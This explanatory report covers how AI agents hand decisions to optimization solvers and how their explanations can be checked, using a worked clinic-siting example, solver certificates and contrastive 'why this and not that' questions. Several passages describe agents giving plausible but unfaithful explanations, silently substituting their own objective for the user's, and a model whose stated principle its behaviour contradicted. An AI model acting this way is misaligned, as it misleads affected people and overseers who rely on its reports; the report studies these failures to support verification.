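# Explaining Decisions That AI Agents Leave to Numerical Optimizers

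## How an agent hands a decision to an optimizer

Mathematical optimization is the branch of applied mathematics for picking the best of many possible choices when limits on money, time or capacity rule some of them out. Hospitals use it to schedule operating rooms, and delivery companies use it to plan routes. For most of its history, specialists in operations research wrote these problems out by hand and gave them to a solver, a program that searches for the best answer and may prove that none is better. AI agents can now write the problems too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by running code and using other tools. When the task is a choice involving numbers, the agent can write it as an optimization problem, run a solver, and carry out the solver's answer.

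An agent's action is hard to explain when a numerical solver chose it. The solver, not the language model, compared the options, using a calculation over numbers and inequalities that contains no argument. Its output is a list of values, so the agent has to write any explanation separately, after the decision. That explanation may be true of the calculation or may only sound right, and the way to find out is to check it against the problem the solver solved.

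### Four possible clinics

Suppose a health authority has a budget of 10 and four places where it could open a clinic. It asks an agent to choose among them to get as many patient visits as possible.

| Site | Cost | Visits (thousands) | People with no other clinic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| East | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| South | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| West | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The agent turns this into an *optimization model*, the written problem that the solver takes as input. The *decision variables* are the quantities the solver may set. Here there are four, one per site, each equal to 1 if the clinic opens and 0 if it does not. The *objective* is the quantity that the solver has to maximize or minimize, and the *constraints* are the conditions that every acceptable answer must meet. Written out:

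$$\text{maximize}\quad 10x_N + 7x_E + 5x_S + 9x_W$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad 5x_N + 4x_E + 3x_S + 6x_W \le 10, \qquad x_N, x_E, x_S, x_W \in \{0,1\}$$

This is a tiny case of a mixed-integer program. In the general form that *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (2026) gives, the solver minimizes $c^Tx$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and to bounds on each variable, and some of the variables have to be whole numbers. (Maximizing visits is the same as minimizing their negative.)

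The formula doesn't use the last column of the table. The solver would return the same plan whether 8 thousand or 80 thousand people in West had no other clinic.

A *feasible* solution is one that satisfies every constraint. An *optimal* solution is a feasible one that no other feasible solution beats on the objective. Four yes-or-no decisions make sixteen combinations, few enough to check by hand. Any three clinics cost at least 12, and North and West together cost 11, so these combinations are over budget. That leaves five pairs, the four single clinics, and opening nothing. The best single clinic is North, which brings 10 thousand visits.

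| Feasible pair | Cost | Visits (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| North + East | 9 | 17 |
| West + East | 10 | 16 |
| North + South | 8 | 15 |
| West + South | 9 | 14 |
| East + South | 7 | 12 |

North and East win with 17, and 1 of the budget stays unspent.

The example is small but realistic. Ethiopia's health ministry is upgrading rural health posts to handle childbirth and postnatal care, and it cannot afford to upgrade them all at once. According to *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (2025), the national roadmap calls for more than 2,000 of these facilities at $300,000 to $400,000 each, or at least $600 million before staff and equipment. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing the sites, built with the ministry and the Ethiopian Public Health Institute. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the location that would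 cover the most additional people, and a language model moves up to two facilities per round between districts, based on written advice from experts. A site may therefore be on the final list because of the population figures, the expert advice, or both.

### How a solver reaches its answer

Listing every combination is impractical for all but small problems. Fifty candidate sites allow about $10^{15}$ combinations, and real problems are far larger. Solvers instead rule out whole groups of plans without checking each one. To do this, they use a *relaxation*, an easier version of the problem that usually allows fractional decisions.

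If fractions of a clinic are allowed, the best plan funds clinics in order of visits per unit of cost. In thousands of visits, North gives 2 per unit, East 1.75, South about 1.67 and West 1.5. The relaxed plan therefore opens North and East in full and spends the last unit of budget on a third of South, for a total of 18⅔ thousand visits. A third of a clinic can't be opened, but the total is still useful because every real plan also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so none can bring more than 18⅔ thousand visits.

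*Branch and bound*, the core algorithm of modern solvers for problems of this kind, applies the same trick over and over. In the clinic problem it can run like this:

1. South came out fractional, so the solver splits the problem into one half with South closed and one half with South open. The relaxation of each half gives 18.5.
2. It takes the South-closed half first. Now West is the fractional clinic, so it splits on West.
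3. With South and West both closed, the relaxation opens North and East in full. Nothing is fractional, so this is a real plan, worth 17.
4. With South closed and West open, the relaxation opens West and four fifths of North, worth exactly 17. No plan in this branch can do better than the one from step 3, and the solver discards the branch.
5. The South-open half takes six more subproblems. None of them contains a plan worth more than 17.

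After eleven subproblems, counting the original one, the solver has an answer and a proof that no plan is better. Commercial solvers add features such as extra constraints that tighten the relaxation and quick heuristics that find real plans early, but the logic is the same.

The *optimality gap* is the difference between the value of the best solution found so far and the best value not yet ruled out. If time ran out after step 4, the solver would have a plan worth 17 thousand visits but could not rule out one worth 18.5 thousand. The gap would be 1.5 thousand visits, or about 9% of the plan's value. Under the usual stopping rule, the solver runs until the gap reaches zero or time runs out (*Collab-Solver*, 2025). A gap of zero proves that the plan is optimal. If time runs out first, the solver has only a plan and a bound on the best possible value.

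### Writing, solving, reporting

An agent handles the clinic decision in three steps. First, a language model reads the request and writes the optimization model, typically as a short Python program. In the second step, the only one that compares plans, a solver runs on that model and returns four values, the number 17, and the status "optimal". Finally, a language model reads this output and recommends opening North and East, which will serve 17 thousand visits within the budget.

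*ORPilot* (Xie, 2026) describes an open-source system of the same name that works this way on industrial-size problems. Several language-model agents share the first step. One interviews the user, asking at most one question per turn, until the objective, variables, constraints and data requirements are clear. Another specifies which data files the user must supply. A third computes whatever the files lack, such as distances between towns when the user has only coordinates. A fourth writes the solver program. If the program crashes, or the solver finds that no solution is feasible or that the objective has no limit, the system sends the error back to the language model for another attempt. The system can also save the finished optimization model to a file, so that someone can inspect it or rerun it later without a language model.

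Xie's largest test was a supply network with 50 production sites, 50 distribution centers, 500 customers and 500 products over twelve months. The interview transcript shows where the pieces of the optimization model came from. The agent first asked about the goal, and the user's answer, to maximize profit, became the objective. The user later mentioned that all customer demand had to be met every month, and the generated code enforces this with one equation for each customer, product and month. The agent supplied other pieces itself. When it listed the twelve data files it needed, it also specified that a missing row in the production capacity file would mean unlimited capacity. A convention like that is easy to overlook, but it can determine which factory runs.

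Gurobi, a commercial solver, then ran on a problem with 9,714,000 variables and 963,492 constraints and returned a plan with a profit of $155,729,604.44. For the third step, a reporter agent read the output files and wrote a summary in plain English. The plan left nine of the fifty production sites idle, and the agent wrote that these sites are more expensive, have lower capacity, or serve areas that nearby sites cover better. The pipeline has no step that checks which of these reasons applies to which site. The agent's suggestions for further work include such a check, a sweep over production costs.

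Monteiro, Fagundes and colleagues (2026), in *OptiAgent*, put most of their effort into the first step. Their system has six agents in a row, for interpretation, formulation, analysis, validation, code and solving, with four feedback loops that send work back to an earlier agent, at most three times per loop. On one test problem, about a food factory that has to train new workers while meeting rising demand, the validation agent rejected the first formulation. It had found three faults, among them an equation for week 1 that referred to a backlog in week 0, a variable that the formulation had never defined. The second version passed. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying language model, the system reached the correct optimal value on 84.34% of the problems in IndustryOR, a set drawn from industrial cases. (A faulty optimization model often solves without any error message, so the failures need not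 look like failures.)

OptiAgent's designers stress that a user can audit all of this. A user can indeed read the drafts of the optimization model and the objections to them, which show how the problem was formulated. But everything in the record except the solver's own output was written before the solver ran, so the record does not show why the solver returned one plan rather than another.

Some systems go further and forbid the language model to reason about the answer at all. *COOPA* (2026), another multi-agent design for operations research, has a component that passes problems to specialized optimizer agents. Its published instructions require it to delegate in its first block of code, with "No internal reasoning, solver code, or calculations". This is sensible because language models are poor substitutes for a solver, but it leaves the component with no earlier deliberation to report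 if someone later asks why the plan looks as it does.

Agents do not always call a solver. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven frontier language models 31 tasks from paid consulting projects and classified the method behind each final submission. The agents used a general-purpose solver in 78.0% of tasks, compared with 93.5% for the human experts whose solutions the clients had accepted. In 29.6% of tasks, including some where they also used a solver, the agents built at least part of the solution with simple rules, such as always taking the most urgent job next. The largest of these tasks has about 5.6 million whole-number variables, so its solution cannot be checked by hand as the clinic problem's can.

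### Where the reasons are

A useful test of whether something was a reason for the agent's choice is whether changing it could have changed the choice. By this test, the places to look for reasons are the objective, the constraints and the data.

West illustrates the first two. North and West together would bring 19 thousand visits, more than any feasible plan, but they cost 11 and the constraint allows only 10. West and East fit the budget exactly but would bring 16 thousand visits, compared with 17 thousand for the chosen plan. Somebody who wanted to contest the decision would have to argue about the size of the budget in the first case and the goal of maximizing visits in the second. Both reasons also depend on the data. The 9 thousand visits for West presumably came from a forecast or a survey. The solver takes that figure as given, so a bad forecast would produce a bad plan even if the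 calculation were correct.

The objective that the solver received may differ from the one that the user stated, so identifying it takes some care. Wang and colleagues found that agents replaced the full business objective with a score or subgoal of their own design in 26.4% of tasks. The experts did so more often (38.7%), usually to break a hard problem into manageable stages, so the practice is not a sign of sloppiness. But where it happens, the substitute score is the immediate reason for a choice, and an explanation that cites only the user's goal is incomplete. The agent may also never have recorded the substitution. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a set of 107 operations research tasks for agents, distinguishes an agent's modeling strategy (how to represent the problem) from its solving strategy (how to get a good answer in the time available). It treats both as implicit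 choices that the agent does not have to submit, so an outsider can examine only the program and its result.

The solver's search is the wrong place to look for an explanation, even though it produced the decision and solvers log it in detail. The eleven subproblems do not include the plan that West's residents would most naturally propose instead, which is to put clinics in West and East. The solver never evaluated that plan because it discarded the whole branch in step 4, based on a plan that included four fifths of a North clinic. That step proves that West and East cannot beat 17, but it would be an absurd explanation of why West has no clinic.

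The path is also arbitrary. If the solver searches the South-open half first, still depth-first within each half, it needs fifteen subproblems instead of eleven and comes across North and South, West and South, and East and South on the way to the same answer, North and East.

On real problems the differences can be large. Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (2026), in *When Solvers Get Moody*, ran the solver SCIP a hundred times on one problem from a standard test library, changing only the random seed, which in their setup also shuffled the order of the constraints and variables. Most runs finished in well under a minute, but eleven were still running at the four-hour limit. The number of subproblems ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640. The mathematical problem was the same every time, so the reasons a plan was optimal were also the same, but an explanation based on the order of the solver's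 steps would have to change with the seed.

To solve the relaxation in each subproblem, solvers commonly use the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the region of feasible solutions in steps called pivots. Each corner corresponds to at least one *basis*, a selection of variables that determines the solution. Several bases can be optimal at once. *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026) points out that these bases certify the same bound but can lead to different fractional solutions and different candidates for the next split. The basis the pivots end on therefore also affects how long the search takes, but not whether North and East is the best plan.

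Ties are an exception. If two plans had tied at 17, the search order could have decided which one the solver returned, and the only true answer to "why this one?" would be that the solver happened to find it first. Similarly, if a solver runs out of time before closing the optimality gap, a different seed might have produced a different plan. Neither case applies to the clinic problem, because North and East is the only optimal plan and the solver proved it optimal.

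The agent recommends North and East, and West's residents ask why. *Explainable Optimization* (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of people who ask such questions. The owner of an optimization model wants to know whether it captures the rules of the business. An operator, such as a dispatcher or a nurse, wants to know which constraints drive the plan and whether it will still work on a bad day. An oversight body wants evidence that the plan meets legal and fairness requirements. West's residents are affected parties, who mostly want to know whether the decision was fair to them and what would change it.

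## What a faithful explanation has to match

Suppose the agent tells West's residents, "West needs a clinic less than the other sites do." This explanation is wrong, though it sounds like a reason a health authority might have. By the authority's own figures, West has more people without another clinic than any other site, and the optimization model does not use those figures anyway.

Researchers distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it seems to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. A faithful explanation of a solver's plan is therefore one whose claims are true of the calculation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' explanations of their own outputs as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cites studies in which people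 found an explanation persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

They also argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. In West, for example, residents who believed the agent's sentence would collect evidence of need, but none of it could change the plan.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. They asked language models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected an explanation with each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

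$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% for 18 language models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 generation, so the explanations carried information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but the model swerved when the researchers swapped the genders.

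The same test is easier to run on a solver. Anyone who has the optimization model can change a number, solve again, and see whether the explanation would have led to the right prediction. For example, the explanation "West lost because it offers the fewest visits per unit of cost" states a correct fact, since West offers 1.5 thousand visits per unit and every other site offers more. Someone who believed it would expect West to stay closed if the budget rose from 10 to 11. Instead, the solver opens North and West, for 19 thousand visits, and closes East. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the data and still not give the reason for the decision. "North and East bring the most visits that the budget allows" passes the test, because applying the same rule to the table gives the right plan at any budget, including 11.

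Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind work on language models, whose answers may differ when the same question is repeated or change because of a comma. A solver has neither problem when there is a single best plan. But their warning that tests that change one input at a time assume each input contributes independently also applies to solvers. If North's forecast fell to 8 thousand visits, West and East would win by 16 to 15, but only with a budget of at least 10. With a budget of 9, the authority could not afford West and East, so North and East would win again.

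### The run, the optimization model and the intentions

This report has so far used "the calculation" loosely. An explanation can describe the solver's run, the optimization model, or the intentions of the people who asked for a plan, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

| Claim | The run | The optimization model | The authority's intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solver split on South, then on West, and finished after eleven subproblems." | True | No bearing | No bearing |
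| "We considered West and East and decided against it." | False: the solver never evaluated that plan | West and East is indeed worse, by 1 thousand visits | No bearing |
| "North and East bring the most visits within the budget." | The run proved it | True | Fits the request |
| "West needs a clinic less." | False | False | False |

The full branching log is accurate but useless as an explanation, because the search order is arbitrary. A language model readily writes that the optimizer considered the alternatives, because people usually do when they choose between options, but the optimizer did not deliberate.

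The explanation "West needs a clinic less" has no support in the run or the optimization model, neither of which includes need, and it contradicts the authority's table, which ranks West first for need. Treating visits as a measure of need wouldn't support it either, because West's forecast of 9 thousand visits is higher than the 7 thousand for East, which got a clinic.

Most explanations should be about the optimization model, because it contains the reasons for the decision. Two common claims need evidence from outside the model. "This plan is optimal" depends on the solver's run, because only the run gives grounds for thinking that no better plan exists. "This plan is what you asked for" depends on what people intended. This claim is false if the agent wrote down a different problem from the one described (a formulation error), and it offers little reassurance if the description left out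 what people cared about (a misspecified objective).

The four groups that Aydın and colleagues distinguish need different parts of this. Owners have to compare the optimization model with the intentions, operators mostly need the optimization model alone, oversight bodies need it together with the record of the run, and affected people often ask about the intentions themselves. Their main criticism is that the field's tools have a lot of *diagnostic power* and little *explanatory value*. For example, an analyst can use a shadow price, the rate at which the best value changes as a constraint is loosened, but a nurse can learn almost nothing from it about why she has the night shift.

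In their own example of a good explanation, a dispatcher tells a driver who expected Route A but got Route B that road construction is affecting Route A today. One sentence is the right length, but the explanation is faithful only if the roadworks are in the travel-time data and the solver would have picked Route A without them. If the solver would have picked Route B anyway, the dispatcher has given the driver a plausible but false explanation.

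Aydın and colleagues also suggest building explainability into the objective, for instance by minimizing cost plus a penalty for plans that are hard to explain. If the penalty changes which plan the optimizer chooses, then ease of explanation is one of the reasons for the choice, and a faithful explanation to the driver has to include it.

### Can "it was optimal" be a reason?

The claim that North and East bring the most visits within the budget can sound more like praise for the plan than an account of why the agent chose it. The case for treating it as the reason goes like this:

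1. The agent carries out whichever plan the solver proves best for the optimization model.
2. For this optimization model, North and East is best.
3. So the agent carries out North and East, and if another plan had been best, it would have carried out that one.

Biologists give similar explanations, and philosophers have argued about whether they work. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, discusses G. A. Parker's study of dung flies. Male dung flies copulate for 36 minutes on average. Copulating longer fertilizes more eggs, with diminishing returns, but leaves less time for finding other females. Searching and guarding take another 156 minutes per cycle. Parker calculated that males would fertilize eggs fastest by copulating for 41 minutes, which is fairly close to the observed average.

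Rice thinks that explaining a strategy requires both showing that it is the best available and adding a premise about why the best strategy is the one to expect. In biology, the premise is that natural selection overrides everything else, which requires idealizations such as an infinite population. Rice thinks the explanation then works without describing any causes, because it shows where the population would end up regardless of the path it took.

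Step 1 above is the same kind of premise, but for an agent it is an ordinary fact about software that we can confirm from a log. Independence from the path also carries over, because the same plan is best whatever order the solver searches in.

Târziu (2019), in *Some Concerns Regarding Explanatory Pluralism*, objects that this argument skips a step. If optimality models do not explain by describing causes, they may explain in some other way or not explain at all, and Rice has to rule out the second possibility. That criticism seems fair in the case of the flies. The solver's case does not depend on whether Rice can do so, because changing a coefficient in the file causes the agent to open different clinics.

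#### Justifying without explaining

Another objection is that optimality shows that the plan is good but not why the agent chose it. This objection relies on the distinction between a *motivating* reason, which moves somebody to act, and a *normative* reason, which counts in favor of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the distinction with John, who donates blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

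The reasons that favor an agent's plan can also differ from the reasons the agent chose it. Suppose that the agent never ran a solver and instead funded sites in order of visits per unit of cost until nothing more fit. It would pick North, then East, and stop. The plan would still be optimal, and its 17 thousand visits would still be a reason to favor it, but the agent would not have chosen it for that reason. With a budget of 11, the rule would pick North and East again and miss the better plan. Some of the agents' solutions in *OR-License* came from simple rules like this one.

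So the objection is correct about some agents, but not about those that carry out whatever plan the solver proves best, because they choose the plan for the same reason that justifies it. An overseer can check the record to see which case applies.

Babic and colleagues would reply that faithfulness matters less than it seems. An appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and normally does not ask what really moved the judge. They think that people subject to automated decisions have a claim to a justification rather than an explanation, and that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. Conversely, people would trust an otherwise fair and transparent rule for allocating organs less once they understood that it slightly penalizes anyone who drives a red sports car.

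They are right that West's complaint ends in a question about values, and solver output cannot settle whether maximizing visits is acceptable when 8,000 people have no other clinic. But their case against explanation is about opaque systems, whose real reasons are out of reach, and they still favor simple models that people can read. An optimization model may be large, but every term in it is written down. Justifying the decision also requires explaining it faithfully, because residents can only judge whether the reason was good if they know what it was. If the agent tells residents that West needs a clinic less, they will spend the public meeting arguing about a figure that played no part in the decision.

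#### Why this objective?

The optimality explanation also does not cover why the agent maximized visits, because "why did you choose this plan?" can be more than one question. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces this idea through several philosophers. One of them, Garfinkel, used the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that's where the money is. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

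In Bas van Fraassen's general account, a why-question asks why something is the case *in contrast to* the other members of some set, and the context determines which answers are relevant. If the set is the ten feasible plans, "because it brings the most visits" is a complete answer. If the set is the objectives the agent might have written down, the answer is "because the authority asked for as many visits as possible." If the authority had instead asked to reach as many people with no other clinic as possible, the best plan would have been West and South, which reaches 12 thousand of them.

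The choice of contrast also settles which true facts are worth mentioning. Another philosopher in Miller's survey, Hesslow, points out that people blame a barn fire on a dropped cigarette and not on oxygen, because barns that don't burn have oxygen too. If residents ask why the authority did not choose West and East, the budget is like the oxygen, since both plans fit within it. If they ask about North and West, the budget is the cigarette. (Finding the right contrast in a problem with thousands of variables takes a calculation of its own.)

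An agent should still answer the question people are asking, even when a different one is easier to answer. Aydın and colleagues describe a patient whose surgery is delayed because a trauma case took the only available anesthetist. The shortage is a true explanation, but the patient also needs to hear that there is a clinical priority rule and what it is for.

#### Ties

The argument does not explain a choice between tied plans. Suppose West's forecast were 10 thousand visits instead of 9 thousand. West and East would then bring 17 thousand, the same as North and East. Optimality would explain why the agent chose one of those two plans over the other eight, but not why it chose North and East over West and East.

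Unexplained tie-breaking causes trouble even when nobody is complaining. In *The Refutation Gap*, which concerns finding the smallest circuit for a given task, Pandey (2026) reimplemented a well-known algorithm whose published description does not specify how to break ties. The new version matched the published circuit size on one test case but gave 108 instead of 106 on another and 110 instead of 111 on a third. Pandey attributes the differences to tie-breaking but notes that this explanation is only a verbal argument.

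An authority can justify how it breaks a tie by choosing a second criterion in advance. "Prefer the cheaper plan" would select North and East, which costs 9 instead of 10, while "Prefer the plan that reaches more people with no other clinic" would select West and East, which reaches 11 thousand such people instead of 5 thousand. The authority could also draw lots and say so. Babic and colleagues think a random process might be justifiable for handing out scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not for deciding who gets an organ in ordinary circumstances. A solver's search order is neither a criterion nor a fair lottery, and the authority should not present it as either.

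### Earning the word "optimal"

All of this assumes that the plan is optimal. Solvers are complicated programs, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* (2024) notes that even the best sometimes report optimality falsely or return "solutions" that break the constraints. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) documents such errors. Its program repeatedly passes subproblems to a standard solver, and a second, proof-producing solver checked the answers that mattered. On a test set of 1,786 problems, the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported optimality nine times, on four of the problems. A version of the solver SCIP that uses exact arithmetic, and so should be immune to rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

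Errors this rare should worry somebody whose agents solve thousands of problems a day without human review, even though they would not worry somebody planning four clinics.

The first requirement is a record from which a stranger could repeat the run:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The optimization model, as a file that the solver can read | "Optimal" means optimal for this file, and the agent might write a different one next time |
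| The data and where they came from | A reviewer can trace West's 9 thousand visits back to a forecast |
| The solver and its exact version | Another version may have different bugs or break ties differently |
| All settings, including tolerances | A loose tolerance can make a second-best plan count as optimal |
| The random seed and the number of threads | They affect the search order, and so the choice between tied plans |
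| The time limit and the time actually used | They show whether the search finished or ran out of time |
| The status, the best value, the bound and the gap | For the clinics: optimal, 17, 17 and 0 |

In their tests on nonlinear problems, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, counted a problem as solved once the relative gap fell to 0.01%. That tolerance is reasonable, but on the $155.7 million supply network that ORPilot planned, a gap of that size would be about $15,600. In the clinic problem, a tolerance of 20% would let a solver stop at West and East if it found that pair first, because 16 is within 20% of the first bound, 18⅔.

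The record should also show the limits that the software actually applied, which may differ from those in the configuration file. Pandey allowed 150 seconds per problem for proving and checking. Four problems ran over, and Pandey was about to report them as resisting proof. It then turned out that the program had stopped one of them after 123 seconds, because its allowance had silently shrunk to whatever remained of an overall budget. With the limit removed, all four proofs checked. (A run that truly ends without a proof needs a different kind of explanation.)

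#### Two halves of the claim

Pandey's title refers to the two halves of an optimality claim. The first is that a plan worth 17 thousand visits exists. Anyone can check this without a solver by adding up the costs and visits of North and East. On a larger problem, a short script can check every constraint. It should use exact arithmetic and the original data, because a solver usually works on a simplified version of the problem and accepts small violations.

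The second half is that no plan is worth more. Here there is nothing to inspect, and normally the reader has only the solver's word. The remedy is for the solver to write out a proof, called a *certificate*, that a separate program can check. SCIP 10.0 can do this in a format named VIPR. The file contains the problem in exact arithmetic, the solution with the claimed bounds, and a list of new inequalities, each of which has to follow from earlier ones by one of three rules:

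- **Combining.** Multiply known inequalities by numbers that are not negative, and add them up.
- **Rounding.** If the variables and their coefficients are all whole numbers, round the limit down to a whole number.
- **Splitting.** Assume in turn each of two cases that cover all possibilities, such as West closed and West open, and keep whatever follows in both.

The clinic problem needs only the first two:

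1. Add a quarter of the budget constraint to a quarter of $x_S \le 1$. The result is $1.25x_N + x_E + x_S + 1.5x_W \le 2.75$. No variable is negative, so $x_N + x_E + x_S + x_W \le 2.75$ as well, and rounding gives $x_N + x_E + x_S + x_W \le 2$.
2. Add a sixth of the budget constraint to a sixth of $x_N \le 1$, and drop the terms for East and South. This leaves $x_N + x_W \le \tfrac{11}{6}$, which rounds to $x_N + x_W \le 1$.
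3. Add seven times the first result to three times the second: $10x_N + 7x_E + 7x_S + 10x_W \le 17$. The visits at each site are no larger than these coefficients, so no plan brings more than 17 thousand.

In words, at most two clinics fit the budget, and at most one of them can be North or West. Each clinic contributes at most 7 thousand visits, plus up to 3 thousand more if it is North or West. This certificate is short enough to also serve as an explanation. A certificate from a real solver follows the solver's branches and is unreadable. Pandey's largest was 301 megabytes.

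Nobody has to read the certificate, though. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) explains that a simple program can check it without using the solver. An overseer then has to trust the checker instead of the far larger solver. For VIPR, there is also a formally verified checker, meaning one whose code has been mathematically proved correct.

VIPR cannot express the simplifications that a solver makes before it starts branching, in a step called *presolve*. SCIP's certificate therefore proves optimality only for the simplified problem. A second certificate shows that the final plan is feasible for the original problem, but not that it is optimal. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) shows how to certify the simplifications with another proof format, VeriPB, for problems like the clinics, in which every decision is yes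 or no. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0*, writing these proofs makes presolve take 27% to 54% longer.

#### What the proof costs

Exact arithmetic adds the most computing time. In tests with a two-hour limit, Hojny and colleagues found that SCIP's exact mode solved 161 runs, compared with 342 for the default settings, and was roughly ten times slower. Part of the slowdown comes from features that the exact mode does not support yet. When those features were turned off in the default mode, the exact mode was about three to four times slower. Writing and checking the certificate took no longer than the solving itself.

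The balance is different for other kinds of solver. For Ihalainen and colleagues, writing the proof typically added only 10.7% to the running time, but checking it took nearly six times as long as solving. Of the 741 problems that their program solved with proofs, the checker finished 712 within ten hours each. Pandey's checks took 1.9 times as long as solving. They confirmed all 121 results that the project had previously accepted without checking them, using a simple counting argument for ten. Pandey remarks that this outcome makes certification look unnecessary, but that nobody could have known it beforehand.

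Certificates are therefore practical for small and medium problems with serious consequences, which include much of public planning. When exact solving does not finish, the next best option is to check feasibility exactly and run a second, unrelated solver, though agreement between the two is evidence rather than proof.

#### When the agent rewrites the problem

Agents can also rewrite an optimization model to make it easier to solve, but any proof then covers only the rewritten version. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for this step. It accepts a rewrite only with a proof that every feasible solution of either version can be turned into a feasible solution of the other that is no worse. In the clinic problem, adding "open at most two clinics" would pass, but allowing one-third of a clinic in South would fail because no real plan is as good as the fractional plan worth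 18⅔.

Bai and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection. RPX certified every rewrite in a median of 0.312 seconds, excluding the time to produce the proofs. In a separate test, it rejected all 12,544 invalid certificates. RPX compares two optimization models, so it cannot check whether the original model matched what the user asked for.

RPX preserves the best value but not the list of good plans. A rewrite that kept the North and East plan and deleted the other nine would pass, because each deleted plan has a replacement that is at least as good. If the West and East plan had tied for first place, the rewrite could still delete it without breaking the rules. Anyone looking for ties has to go back to the original optimization model.

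#### Listing the runners-up

To find ties, solve the problem, forbid the answer, and solve again. For the clinics, the constraint that forbids North and East and nothing else is

$$(1 - x_N) + (1 - x_E) + x_S + x_W \ge 1,$$

which requires at least one of the four decisions to change. The solver now returns West and East, worth 16 thousand visits. That is less than 17, so there was no tie. Forbidding that plan too gives North and South, with 15 thousand, and the process continues until the value drops below whatever threshold the authority regards as close. Some solvers have a built-in option that does this.

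A large problem may have millions of near-ties that differ only in a trivial detail, such as which of two identical trucks takes a route. Aydın and colleagues argue that the alternatives worth showing are feasible, close in value and meaningfully different. Raising the 1 on the right-hand side of the constraint is a simple way to require more difference. With a 3 there, the solution must drop both North and East, and the best remaining choice is West and South, with 14 thousand visits.

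The list also shows that the optimal plan, North and East, leads by 1,000 visits, or about 6%. If the forecasts are only accurate to within 10%, the proof of optimality still holds for the numbers in the file, but the authority would be unwise to tell West's residents that their plan is certainly worse.

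## Answering "why this and not that?"

West's residents want to know why the authority chose North and East rather than a plan with a clinic in West. Philosophers call the alternative a questioner has in mind the *foil*. An account of why the chosen plan beat the foil is a *contrastive explanation*.

A foil is rarely a complete plan. Residents who ask for a clinic in West have probably not worked out which other clinic should close to pay for it, but the solver can do that for them.

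### Adding the foil and solving again

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Write the foil as one or more extra constraints. For a clinic in West, that is $x_W = 1$.
2. Add them to the saved optimization model, change nothing else, and solve again.
3. Compare the new plan and its value with the original.

When the solver has to open a clinic in West, it chooses West and East, which would bring 16 thousand visits. The answer to the residents is that the best plan with a clinic in West would bring 1 thousand fewer visits than North and East. When the solver has to open one in South, it chooses North and South, which would bring 15 thousand visits, 2 thousand fewer than North and East.

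This loss is the cost of the foil. If $z^*$ is the best value of the original problem and $z^*_{\text{foil}}$ is the best value with the extra constraints, then for a maximization problem

$$\text{cost of the foil} = z^* - z^*_{\text{foil}} \ge 0.$$

Adding constraints cannot improve on the optimal plan, because every plan that satisfies them was already available in the original problem. If the second run returns a better plan than the first, an overseer can conclude that either the first plan was not optimal or the agent changed something else between the runs. Step 2 should therefore start from the saved file, not a new draft.

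Some foils allow no feasible plan. North and West together cost 11, so the solver reports that the extended problem is infeasible, and the foil has no cost to report.

The explanation can leave out whatever the two plans share, like the oxygen in Hesslow's barn fire. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) formalize this for logical formulas, defining a contrast as a reason for each of the two outcomes plus a part common to both. Together, these three parts must be as short as possible, with as much as possible in the common part. In the clinic problem, East goes in the common part because both plans include it, so the only difference is that North would bring 10 thousand visits and West 9 thousand.

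### The questions people ask

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected questions about the output of planners, programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Fifteen participants watched videos of plans from three settings and asked 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and 151 fell into seven contrastive types. Each type corresponds to a constraint:

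| Question | Times asked | Extra constraint | Clinic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 | Leave the action out | North closed: West and East, 16 |
| Why this action here and not that one? | 35 | Use the other action at that point | East closed, West open: West and South, 14 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | 17 | Include the action | West open: West and East, 16 |
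| Why does this action come before (or after) that one? | 10 | Reverse the order | None |
| Why does this action happen outside a certain period? | 6 | Allow it only within the period | None |
| Why at this time and not earlier (or later)? | 6 | Move it by at least a given amount | None |
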